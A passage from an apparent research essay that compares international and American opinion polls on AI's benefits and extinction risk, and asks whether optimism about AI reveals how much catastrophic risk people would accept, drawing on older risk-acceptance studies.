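The World Risk Poll covers many more countries and describes AI in more dramatic terms. Its questions are part of Gallup's annual world survey, which uses random national samples of people aged 15 and over in most countries. The latest wave with the AI question, in 2021, surveyed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists that question under 2019 and 2021 but not under 2023 or 2025. The answers therefore predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

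In 2021 the interviewer described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", then asked whether it would "mostly HELP or mostly HARM" people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. If respondents asked what this meant, the interviewer told them to go by their own understanding, and to say so if they had no opinion.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) gives these worldwide results:

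| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Mostly help | 39% |
| Mostly harm | 28% |
| Neither | 2% |
| No opinion | 22% |
| Don't know or refused | 8% |

Nearly a third of people gave no verdict for or against AI. Excluding them raises the share who expected AI to help from 39% to 58%. That is close to the 57% whom Flanders and Nungsari found to be favourable in the World Values Survey after excluding people without a clear answer. The results had barely changed since 2019, when 40% expected help and 30% expected harm in the countries that took part in both waves.

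The question is more precise than the Ipsos statement because it specifies whom AI will affect and over what period. But respondents give only a forecast, and an economist can't infer from it even the minimum cutoff that "more benefits than drawbacks" could provide on a generous reading. Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 90% chance of curing most diseases and a 10% chance of killing everyone. She can truthfully say that it will mostly help, since that is far more likely. She may still want AI development stopped, because the highest extinction risk she would accept is 1%.

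In the same poll, Gallup also asked a question closer to physical danger: whether people would feel safe in a car without a human driver. Worldwide, 27% said yes and 65% said no, and in no country did more than 45% say yes. In South Korea, 70% expected AI to mostly help people, so at least a quarter of South Koreans must have expected this without saying they would feel safe in a driverless car. Feeling safe is a belief about risk rather than a willingness to accept it, and some people would ride in a car that frightened them if it saved enough time. Even so, these people's general optimism about AI didn't make them confident about trusting it with their own lives.

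Respondents could also interpret "harm" differently. In 16 countries, people who had experienced discrimination because of their race, nationality, skin colour or sex were at least ten percentage points more likely than others to expect AI to be harmful. These countries included Norway, Denmark and Sweden, even though all three are among the ten most optimistic in the poll. Researchers and governments had already warned that AI could make biased decisions about jobs and credit, and some respondents may have had this in mind. If so, their answers concern unfair treatment and are very weak evidence of their views on extinction.

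### Where the country rankings agree

Published figures from both the World Risk Poll and Pew's survey are available for six countries. The table takes these figures from Lloyd's Register Foundation and from Poushter and colleagues.

| Country | 2021: AI will mostly help | 2021: AI will mostly harm | 2025: more excited | 2025: equally both | 2025: more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70% | 15% | 22% | 61% | 16% |
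| Japan | 62% | 13% | 16% | 55% | 28% |
| Germany | 59% | 20% | 17% | 53% | 29% |
| Sweden | 58% | 14% | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| United States | 32% | 34% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| Kenya | 25% or less | 57% | 17% | 43% | 31% |

The five rich countries rank in the same order from most to least hopeful in 2021 as from least to most concerned in 2025. Japan, Germany and Sweden are too close together to rank confidently, since a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three points. But South Korea is clearly at the hopeful end in both surveys and the United States at the worried end, even though the surveys were four years apart and used different questions.

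The agreement disappears if the ranking uses the share of people who are mainly excited. Sweden then ties with South Korea, and Japan ranks slightly below Kenya. In 2021, 62% of Japanese people expected AI to mostly help, but four years later only 16% were mainly excited about it. Some may have changed their minds, but people can also expect a technology to be useful without finding it exciting.

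### Where they disagree

Kenyans were far more pessimistic than Americans in 2021 but considerably less concerned than Americans in 2025. Between those years, AI went from something most people knew only by reputation to a free tool on their phones. The wording of the questions probably mattered too. Poushter and colleagues found that even in 2025 fewer than half of Kenyans had heard or read anything about AI. Someone who has never heard of AI may have nothing to go on but the question's description of robots that think for themselves, and might well react differently to a question about AI in daily life.

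Religion may have strengthened that reaction. In the 2021 poll, 48% of people who said religion was not important in their daily lives expected AI to mostly help, compared with 32% of those who said it was. The gap was just as wide among people with internet access and a post-secondary education, at 64% and 47%. Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that the idea of artificial intelligence makes many people uneasy on theological grounds. If so, describing AI as machines that "think" would lower the results in religious countries more than asking about products and services would. Someone who objects to thinking machines on principle may also refuse to weigh them against economic growth, and so have no risk cutoff above zero.

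The surveys disagree most about whether rich or poor countries are more favourable to AI. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 48% of people in Northern and Western Europe expected AI to mostly help, compared with 30% in Latin America and 22% in Eastern Africa. By contrast, Ipsos finds Latin Americans more excited than Europeans, and in the Melbourne–KPMG study, Gillespie and colleagues find more trust and acceptance in emerging economies than in advanced ones. An economist who used the 2021 poll to decide which countries might tolerate more risk would choose almost the opposite set from one who used Ipsos or the Melbourne–KPMG study.

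Timing can't be the only explanation, because Pew and the Melbourne researchers did their fieldwork within a few months of each other and still found different patterns. In Pew's data, the median share of people who are mainly excited is about 16% in both the nine middle-income countries and the 16 high-income ones. The median share who are mainly concerned is 31% in the middle-income countries and 36% in the high-income ones. These differences are small compared with the 19-point gap in acceptance that the Melbourne researchers report.

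Some of the contrast must come from the questions, since excitement and acceptance are different attitudes, but the samples also differ. Pew interviewed people face to face in the poorer countries, while the Melbourne researchers used online panels, which can't include people without internet access.

The 2021 poll allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Among people with internet access, 44% said that AI would mostly help and 26% that it would mostly harm. Among people without access, the figures were 28% and 32%. In Central and Western Africa, only 27% of people had used the internet in the past month, and the region's overall result was 30% help and 37% harm. If the worldwide differences of 16 and 6 points also applied there, about 42% of the region's internet users would say help and 33% harm, and a survey of only those users would make the region look optimistic.

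In Eastern Africa, where 29% had been online, the same calculation changes the result from 22% help and 51% harm to about 33% help and 47% harm, so more internet users would still expect harm than help. The real effect is probably smaller in both regions, because the worldwide gap between people with and without access partly reflects differences between rich and poor countries. Online samples can therefore explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

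Brazil looks optimistic about AI in one survey and worried in another. In the Public First survey that Zhang and Johnson describe, Brazilians had the fourth most favourable balance of opinion among 15 countries on whether AI would make society better or worse. In Pew's survey they are among the most worried, with 48% mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited, almost the same as Americans. The share who are mainly concerned rises from 32% of Brazilians under 35 to 60% of those aged 50 and over, so a sample with too many young people would make Brazil look less worried than it is. But even among the young, nearly a third are mainly concerned, so part of the contrast is probably real. A person can expect AI to improve society and still feel more worried than excited about living through the change.

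A random sample can still be biased if few people respond. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports that the median response rate in the 2025 wave was 3% in Northern and Western Europe, where Gallup interviews by telephone, and 70% or more in sub-Saharan Africa, where it nearly always interviews face to face. If European rates were similarly low in 2021, the few Germans or Swedes who agreed to a long interview may have been more trusting than those who refused, which would make their countries look more optimistic about AI than they were.

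Translation is harder to assess. For the World Risk Poll, an independent reviewer checks each translation, and interviewers must read the script exactly as written. These steps prevent gross errors, but they can't ensure that "concerned" or "mostly harm" sounds equally strong in every language.

Surveys in Australia can be run entirely in English, so they give a rough idea of how much results can vary without translation. In 2021, 43% of people in Australia and New Zealand expected AI to mostly help and 26% expected it to mostly harm. In 2024, *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, a poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that 45% thought the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential risks and 52% thought the reverse. Australians in the Melbourne study a few months later were warier still. HCAMag's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*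 reports that 36% were willing to trust AI and 78% were concerned about negative outcomes, although half used it regularly. In Pew's 2025 survey, 49% were mainly concerned about AI and 13% were mainly excited.

Australians may have grown more worried over those four years, but the difference in wording alone could explain much of the gap. If the Lowy and Pew samples are comparable and opinion changed little between them, at least 32% of Australians think AI's benefits outweigh its risks but are not mainly excited about it. These people count as optimists in the Lowy poll but not in Pew's, and neither organisation asked how large a risk they would accept.

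## American surveys that ask about both overall good and extinction

In April 2023, the American think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a sample of US adults whether AI would do more good than harm, how likely it was to cause human extinction, and whether researchers should pause some of their AI work. More than 1,000 technology leaders had recently called for a pause of at least six months in the development of some large AI systems. Because the same people answered all three questions, an analyst can check whether optimists oppose precautions against catastrophe.

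For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) surveyed 2,523 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete studies. Participants saw only that the survey was about "current attitudes", so those interested in AI had no special reason to join. Elsey and Moss kept the 2,444 who completed the questions and passed two attention checks, then adjusted the answers to match the US adult population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. This can correct for a shortage of older people, for example, but not for differences between older people on Prolific and older people in general.

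| Question | Estimated answers of US adults |
|---|---|
| Will AI do more good or more harm? | 48% more good, 31% more harm, 19% an even balance |
| Pause some kinds of AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral, 4% don't know |
| Regulate AI as the government regulates medicines? | 70% yes, 21% no, 9% don't know |
| Extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |

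The share of optimists depends heavily on how a pollster asks. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss suspect made people imagine something hostile. Elsey and Moss also let people choose from more levels of good and harm, so those who leaned slightly one way may have felt less need to choose the middle. An economist who treated optimism as a sign of risk tolerance would have counted five times as many risk-tolerant people in their poll as in Monmouth's.

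### Whether optimists oppose precaution

Elsey and Moss used a regression to relate support for a pause to people's other views on AI, controlling for characteristics such as age, sex, education and party. Support was higher among people who expected more harm, worried more or thought extinction within 50 years was more likely. Those who clearly expected more good than harm were "especially likely to oppose" a pause. Optimists were also more likely to oppose regulation.

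Optimism therefore partly predicts attitudes to precaution, and differences in perceived extinction risk don't fully explain this. Elsey and Moss varied one answer in their model while holding the others at their median, so they in effect compared optimists and pessimists who gave the same answer about extinction. The optimists may have expected larger benefits, which justify a higher cutoff in Jones's model. But when two people both call extinction "slightly likely", one may mean 0.1% and the other 5%. An optimist may also oppose a pause because she thinks it would fail.

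A group can be especially likely to oppose a pause even if most of its members don't. Optimists made up 48% of adults and opponents of the pause only 25%, so even if every opponent was an optimist, nearly half of the optimists did not oppose it. But they may have been neutral or undecided, so the totals don't prove that any optimist supported the pause. For regulation, only 30% of adults did not support it, so at least 18% of adults were optimists who wanted AI regulated. That is more than a third of the optimists.

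Support for a pause is also a poor guide to beliefs about extinction. At least 29% of adults supported one without thinking extinction even moderately likely within 50 years. Some may have thought even a slight chance of extinction justified a pause, which would imply a low tolerance for that risk. Others may have wanted time to deal with job losses or misinformation. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but more supportive of a pause.

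A newer poll gives stronger evidence that optimists want precautions. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 34% of Americans expect AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives and 53% expect more harm than good. The last column below is calculated from the published totals.

| Answer in September 2026 | Share of all adults | Smallest possible share of optimists |
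|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | 21% |
| Slow AI development, or stop it until its safety can be evaluated | 77% | 32% |
| Require independent safety standards even if they slow development | 86% | 59% |

In the last row, 14% of adults did not express support for the standards. Even if all of them were optimists, the other optimists, who make up 20% of adults and 59% of all optimists, must have supported the standards. So most people who expect AI to improve their own lives are willing to see it arrive more slowly in return for safety.

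The question about standards is a simple tradeoff question because it mentions a delay. But Quinnipiac did not specify how long the delay would be or how much risk it would remove. A person who would wait six months for a small improvement in safety might refuse to wait 20 years for a large one.

### Putting a number on extinction

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities polled a new sample of 2,407 adults and asked for a percentage instead of using its earlier verbal scale. Rethink Priorities (2023) estimates that the median American answer for the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 15%. The mean, 26%, is misleading because a minority gave very high estimates. The most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people gave exactly zero.

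Rethink Priorities reports that 66% of respondents in the April poll called extinction "not at all likely". Part of the difference may come from the longer period in the June question, but people also seem to use those words for probabilities well above zero. This matters for economists because someone who calls extinction "not at all likely" could mean one chance in a million or a risk close to 4.9%, the most that Jones's planner with γ = 2 accepts for 10% growth.

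Taken literally, the June median implies that half of Americans believed the risk was at least three times that limit. Yet 68% said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not fully understand what the probabilities they give imply, and that the wording and answer options could strongly affect the result. If opinion changed little between the two polls, at least 35% of adults expected more good than harm while giving extinction a chance above zero. Even if we generously assume they had weighed the two, we could conclude only that their cutoffs were also above zero.

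The June poll also asked about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, signed by prominent AI researchers and industry figures, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 59% of adults agreed and 26% disagreed. When Rethink Priorities asked instead whether they supported the statement, 58% did and 22% opposed it. Respondents could agree without saying what governments should give up to make AI a priority. Rethink Priorities cautions that people who agree may still reject specific policies.

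Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked each respondent for both a probability of extinction and a preferred speed of AI progress. In October 2023 they surveyed 396 registered US voters and 118 machine-learning researchers from around the world. Respondents used a slider to rate the likelihood, over "the next decade or two", of 18 harms, the last of which was human extinction. They then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

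Voters thought existential risks were more likely than the researchers did and preferred slower progress, as one would expect if beliefs about danger affect how fast people want AI to advance. But the two groups also differed in other ways. The researchers were 32 on average, were mostly men, and worked in the field that a slowdown would restrain.

A better test would check whether voters who gave extinction a higher probability also wanted slower progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report this, but they have published the anonymised data, so other researchers could calculate it. The estimate would be rough, because weighting the voters to make them representative reduces the sample's precision to that of about 140 randomly chosen people.

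### Polls from 2025 and 2026

The polling company YouGov found in April 2023 that 46% of American citizens were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 37% in March 2025 but had risen again by June (YouGov, 2025). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and the 2026 wave, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

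Liberals may have come to think extinction more likely, but this question can't confirm that. As Elsey and Moss point out, people may answer a question about concern according to how likely they think the outcome is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel. Politics may also affect their answers, since President Trump has opposed slowing AI development.

Even people who call extinction likely may not have thought about it much. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought that humanity would probably go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely (25% of all voters) did not list it. They may think extinction is far off or that politicians can't prevent it. But some may have formed their opinion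 only when the pollster asked, a risk that Elsey and Moss also raise about their own questions.

A poll that Public First conducted for Politico in mid-September 2026 asked 2,064 adults whether AI might destroy humanity and whether its development should pause. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Those groups total 63%, but only 48% of respondents wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk and didn't support a pause. These people weren't necessarily willing to accept the risk, because 22% of respondents didn't know whether development should pause, and all of the 15% could be among them.

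In Australia, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) shows that people can also reject AI without fearing extinction. The company surveyed 3,543 adults by text message in October 2025. It found that 65% said AI creates more problems than it solves, up from 57% in 2023. Half of the sample received the opposite statement, that AI solves more problems than it creates, which limits the effect of people's tendency to agree with the statement they are given. Only 25% said that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, up from 20% in 2023.

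Since 75% of Australians saw no extinction risk from AI within 20 years, at least 40% must have judged AI unfavourably without believing in that risk. That is more than 60% of those who judged it unfavourably. This fits their five most common stated reasons, which were a loss of critical thinking and creativity, inaccurate answers, environmental damage, misinformation and job losses. Australians aged 65 and over were the most likely to say that AI creates more problems than it solves, at 68%, but the least likely to see an extinction risk, at 21%.

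The shares of people who appear to take extinction seriously range from 9% to 73%:

| Poll | What respondents said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Roy Morgan, Australia, October 2025 | Presents a risk of extinction within 20 years | 25% |
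| Jain, mid-2026 | Extinction likely | 27% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | At least somewhat likely to end humanity, no time limit | 44% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that it will end humanity | 46% |
| Politico, in Blaze Media, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that it could threaten human survival | 73% |

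The highest figures come from the latest polls, conducted amid news of warnings from AI researchers and executives. But the wording also matters, since the figures from the two polls of April 2023 range from 9% to 46%. A person can be concerned about something she thinks has a 2% chance of happening, and may also call it a "moderate risk" because the outcome would be so bad.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asks more directly what people want companies to do. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of 2,000 American adults surveyed thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute has an interest in finding public support for caution, because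 it works to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks" and presents the results as a mandate for policymakers.

Other pollsters find similar caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Some of the cautious respondents in the institute's survey must be optimists about AI. The institute cites a Quinnipiac poll from April 2025 in which 38% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. If that poll's sample is comparable to the institute's, at least 33% of Americans were optimists who did not want superhuman AI as quickly as possible, or nearly nine in ten optimists.

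The institute's standard of "proven safe" can't be converted into a cutoff for acceptable extinction risk. One respondent may consider AI safe if the chance of extinction is below 1%, while another may insist on certainty. Even someone with a high cutoff could also give this answer, because it allows for waiting.

### How rarely pollsters ask

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a catalogue of 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, gives an idea of how little evidence exists outside the United States. It sorts similar questions into 37 groups, which hold 856 questions in all. Three of these groups concern extinction:

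| Group | Questions | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about extinction from AI | 3 | 1 |
| Perception of extinction risk from AI | 5 | 2 |
| Concern about extinction or catastrophic risk | 13 | 10 |
| *For comparison:* general assessments of risks and benefits | 124 | 37 |
| *For comparison:* general feelings about AI | 161 | 37 |

The extinction groups hold 21 questions, or 2.5% of those in the catalogue's groups. They cover at most 13 of the 50 countries, and the largest group includes catastrophes short of extinction. Ready Research may have left a few more such questions ungrouped. These counts come from an August 2025 copy of the catalogue, so they miss the newest polls. Still, anyone comparing countries' attitudes to extinction would have no data for most of them. None of the 37 group titles refers to how much risk people would accept.

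### Stating a risk without a benefit

Questions about extinction may mislead in the opposite direction from Ipsos's question about products. Ipsos's question lets people think of AI's everyday benefits without considering catastrophe, while a question about the end of humanity may lead them to forget the benefits. Almost any technology would look unacceptable if respondents heard only about its dangers. Before asking about the speed of AI progress, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 36 questions about the likelihood and impact of harms and none about benefits. Even the final question was about what to do "about risks from advanced AI". By this argument, such surveys make people seem less willing to accept risk than they would be if they knew what AI could offer.

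YouGov tested part of this objection in its April 2023 poll by dividing 1,000 people at random among three versions of a question about a six-month pause:

| Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders' fears of "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| The same fears, plus critics' claim of "enormous social and economic benefits" | 60% | 20% |

Mentioning the benefits lowered support by one point, and a clear majority still supported a pause when the question included no arguments. In Elsey and Moss's poll, which also mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed with the letter, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one. So the public's preference for a pause doesn't seem to depend on pollsters leaving out the other side. But only about 330 people answered each version of YouGov's question, so chance could have hidden a real difference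 of about seven points. The critics' claim was also vague, and respondents might have reacted more strongly to a specific promise, such as a cure for cancer.

People who already use AI were more worried about extinction, even though they should need less reminding of its benefits. In YouGov's poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, but more of them also opposed one, because fewer were unsure. Age may explain some of the difference in concern, since adults under 30 were twice as concerned as those aged 65 and over and probably use AI more.

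More recent surveys suggest that awareness of benefits affects how much precaution people want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Most thought that AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs and that the United States needed it to compete with China. They also thought AI creates more problems than it solves, yet very few wanted to stop it completely. The most common preference was to slow it down. CBS News attributes the reluctance to stop AI to people's hope for useful discoveries and their belief that the country needs to compete. That explanation is plausible, but unlike YouGov in 2023, CBS News did not vary what it told respondents about benefits.

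The objection is much stronger if someone uses these polls to estimate the highest extinction risk people would accept. A six-month pause delays AI's benefits only briefly, so even respondents who expect large benefits can support it without giving up much. Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept a 29% risk of extinction in return for 10% growth and a doubled lifespan, but she might also support the pause if it made AI even slightly safer. A pollster could distinguish her from someone who would refuse a 1% risk only by stating both the danger and the gain, as researchers did in Australia in 2025.

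## Studies that measure perceived benefit and acceptable risk together

Long before pollsters asked about AI, researchers studied how much danger people would accept from technologies such as cars and nuclear power, and whether they would accept more from the ones they found most useful. Their results are the best evidence that optimism about a technology goes with a higher tolerance for its risks.

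### What accident statistics reveal

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer society's tolerance for risk from accident statistics. He assumed that people had arrived, by trial and error, at a roughly acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar technologies. If so, a researcher could work out what risks people found acceptable by comparing each technology's death toll with its benefits.

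Starr measured danger in deaths per hour of exposure. For activities that people choose, such as skiing, he judged the benefit by how much they spent. For services they can hardly avoid, such as electricity, he estimated the contribution to their income. He concluded that the risk people accept, R, rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, B:

R ∝ B³

By this rule, an activity that brought twice the benefit could be eight times as deadly and still be acceptable. Starr also estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those they can't avoid.

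Extending Starr's curve to AI would set the cutoff for acceptable risk far too high. In Jones's model with γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because utility has a ceiling. Starr compared activities that each add a little to people's lives, so his data could not show such a ceiling. Almost everyone would also bear AI's extinction risk involuntarily, and Starr estimated that people tolerate far less involuntary risk than voluntary risk.

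Even for familiar technologies, researchers can infer what risks people accept from deaths only if those people knew about the danger and could have reduced it. A miner may work in an unsafe pit because he can't find another job. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, note that researchers can learn about society's preferences either from recorded statistics, as Starr did, or from surveys. In a survey, they can ask the miner whether he finds the risk acceptable.

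### Asking people how much safer things should be

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, with two colleagues, surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The survey covered 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, swimming, surgery and nuclear power.

Participants rated benefits by giving 10 to the least beneficial item and scoring the others in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice the benefit. They were asked to consider every kind of benefit to society, from jobs and income to enjoyment and health. Ratings of the risk of death worked the same way.

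Participants also said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable. If they thought it was too high, they said how many times safer the item would have to become. If they thought a higher risk would still be acceptable, they said how many times riskier the item could be. Fischhoff and colleagues defined an acceptable risk as one low enough that the drawbacks of making the activity any safer would outweigh the benefits. They distinguished this from the ideal risk, which would be zero.

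This definition comes close to what economists mean by a cutoff, because respondents have to consider what extra safety would cost them. Dividing the risk rating by the adjustment factor, the number of times safer the activity would have to be, gives the acceptable level:

acceptable risk = perceived risk / adjustment factor

Suppose a participant gives motor vehicles a risk rating of 200 and says they should be four times safer. Her acceptable risk level is then 200/4, or 50. The table uses invented figures to compare this with handguns, which were also on the list.

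| | Benefit | Present risk | Times safer it should be | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 200 | 200 | 4 | 50 |
| Handguns | 20 | 200 | 40 | 5 |

She thinks cars and handguns are equally dangerous today, but she would accept ten times as much risk from cars because she thinks they do more good.

*How safe is safe enough?* reports little systematic relationship between the present risks of the 30 items and their benefits, and participants generally thought the present risks were too high. That counts against Starr's assumption that society has already settled on acceptable levels. But once Fischhoff and colleagues adjusted the risks to the levels participants would accept, risk did correlate with benefit. Since present risk had little to do with benefit, the correlation must come mainly from the adjustments, with participants demanding larger safety improvements from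 the activities they found less beneficial.

Jones's planner also accepts more risk when the gain is larger. If people think about AI as these participants thought about cars and surgery, those who expect more benefit from AI should have higher cutoffs for acceptable risk, other things being equal.

### From activities to people

The 1978 correlation compares activities, whereas an opinion poll about AI compares people. Everyone in a town may accept more risk from cars than from handguns because everyone finds cars more useful. That doesn't mean a resident who likes cars more than her neighbour does will accept more risk from them. She may love driving and still insist on better brakes. Her enthusiasm would indicate a higher cutoff only if she and her neighbour were otherwise alike. People in different countries differ in income, age and many other ways that could affect their cutoffs.

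Participants also rated each activity on nine other characteristics, such as how well people understand the risk and how much they dread it. For the same benefit, they would tolerate more risk if it was voluntary, familiar and controllable. For most people, extinction caused by AI would be involuntary, unfamiliar and uncontrollable. Someone who accepts a fairly high risk from surgery because it saves lives might therefore accept much less risk from an AI expected to save as many.

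How dangerous a technology seems depends on more than the number of deaths it causes. Car crashes kill many more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. This fits Jones's caveat that adding up individual deaths may understate how bad people think extinction would be.

An acceptable level calculated this way also depends on what a person believes the present level is. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching materials, lists estimates, collected in 1976, of yearly American deaths from the same 30 activities. The technical estimate for smoking was 150,000 deaths, but the average answer from League members was 6,900. If a League member who gave that answer said smoking should be ten times safer, she would presumably accept 690 deaths a year. A researcher who applied her factor of ten to the technical estimate would conclude that she accepted 15,000.

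The same mistake is possible with AI. "Ten times safer" means a 2% chance of extinction to a person who now puts the chance at 20%, but a 0.01% chance to a person who puts it at 0.1%. A pollster has to know both the starting estimate and the factor.

### Why useful things seem safe

People often link risk and benefit in the opposite direction from the one Starr proposed. *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who think a technology is highly beneficial tend to think its risks are low. Alhakami and Slovic traced this to a general feeling about the technology, with people who like it tending to judge both its risks and its benefits favourably. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes the inverse relation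 as a consistent pattern in research on technologies such as nuclear energy and genetically modified food.

The inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit could mean only that people have noticed which technologies are both safe and useful. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) therefore ran two experiments, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In one, some participants had to judge technologies under time pressure, which left less room for careful reasoning, and the inverse correlation became stronger.

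In the other experiment, participants judged nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about each. Each text described either the benefits or the risks as high or low. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, although the text didn't mention risk. Those who read that the risks were low tended to raise their estimate of the benefits.

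News about a technology's benefits changed how dangerous people believed it was. Some of this change may come from a sensible guess that engineers take more care over a valuable technology. Optimism may therefore not show that people accept more risk, because their beliefs about the danger can change while the most risk they would accept stays the same.

The method of Fischhoff and colleagues shows how a researcher could mistake a lower estimate of risk for greater tolerance of it. A woman might rate the risk of a technology at 200 and want it to be four times safer. After reading about its benefits, she rates the risk at 100 and wants it to be only twice as safe. Her acceptable level of risk is 50 both times (200/4, then 100/2), so only her estimate of the danger has changed.

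If someone comes to favour AI after reading about new cancer treatments, the article may have raised the level of risk they would accept or lowered the risk they perceive. A pollster who asks only whether they favour AI can't tell which.

Stating the risk in the question helps but may not fully solve the problem, because respondents may not believe the figure. Someone told that AI will cure cancer but has a 5% chance of causing extinction might answer as though the chance were 1%. She would then appear to accept a risk five times as large as the one she had in mind. Researchers could check for this by asking afterwards how likely she thinks the catastrophe is.

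### Support for using AI and support for controlling it

Research on AI has so far drawn more on studies of perceived risk and benefit than on the question about acceptable risk. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults online in spring 2021. They asked separately whether AI would benefit the respondent and society. They also asked how far people agreed that AI should be used, that it should be "carefully managed" and that the government should regulate it. Respondents answered first about AI in general. They then read a short description of the possible benefits and harms of each of three uses, out of six that included medical diagnosis and autonomous weapons, and answered about those.

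About 45% thought AI would benefit them personally, and about as many thought it would benefit society. To explain support for AI, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues built a statistical model that included demographic characteristics, the two perceived benefits and four broad values: individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and scepticism about technology. In this model, people who saw more benefit were much more supportive of using AI, but perceived benefit had far less effect on whether they wanted AI managed or regulated.

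The share of the variation in people's answers that the model accounts for shows the same contrast:

| Attitude | Full model | Model without the effects of the four values |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be used | 47% | 46% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 24% | 9% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20% | 8% |

With the values left out, perceived benefit and demographic characteristics still accounted for almost as much of the variation in support for use, but less than half as much of the variation in support for management and regulation.

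Many people's support for using AI therefore doesn't show that they accept its risks. Respondents with higher incomes, for example, were more supportive of AI's use but also more likely to want it managed and regulated. Older and more conservative respondents were less supportive of its use but also less keen on regulation. Elsey and Moss found a stronger link two years later, when optimists were more likely than others to oppose regulation. They asked about a specific regime modelled on the government's approval of medicines, which may have made people think harder about the drawbacks of regulation than they would when asked whether AI should be "carefully managed".

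O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that people who were more averse to risk in everyday life were more supportive of AI. They had expected the opposite, because cautious people tend to be wary of other new technologies. Their model treats scepticism about technology as a separate value, which may account for some of the caution that would otherwise reduce support for AI. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people support AI because they like taking risks. Cautious people may have supported it because they expected it to make life safer, for instance by detecting diseases earlier.

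O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that perceived benefit "drives" attitudes to AI use, but they assumed that causal direction in their model. They acknowledge that models with different assumptions could fit the same data equally well. Support could come first, as when a person supports AI because her employer depends on it and then persuades herself that it is good for society. They also found only "mild support" in their statistical tests for an effect of perceived benefit on the three attitudes taken together.

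The survey did not measure how dangerous people thought AI was, so it cannot show whether those who expected more benefit also saw less risk. It also did not measure how much danger they would accept. The descriptions mentioned harms such as wrong diagnoses and a reckless arms race, but gave no probabilities.

### How experts and the public weigh risk

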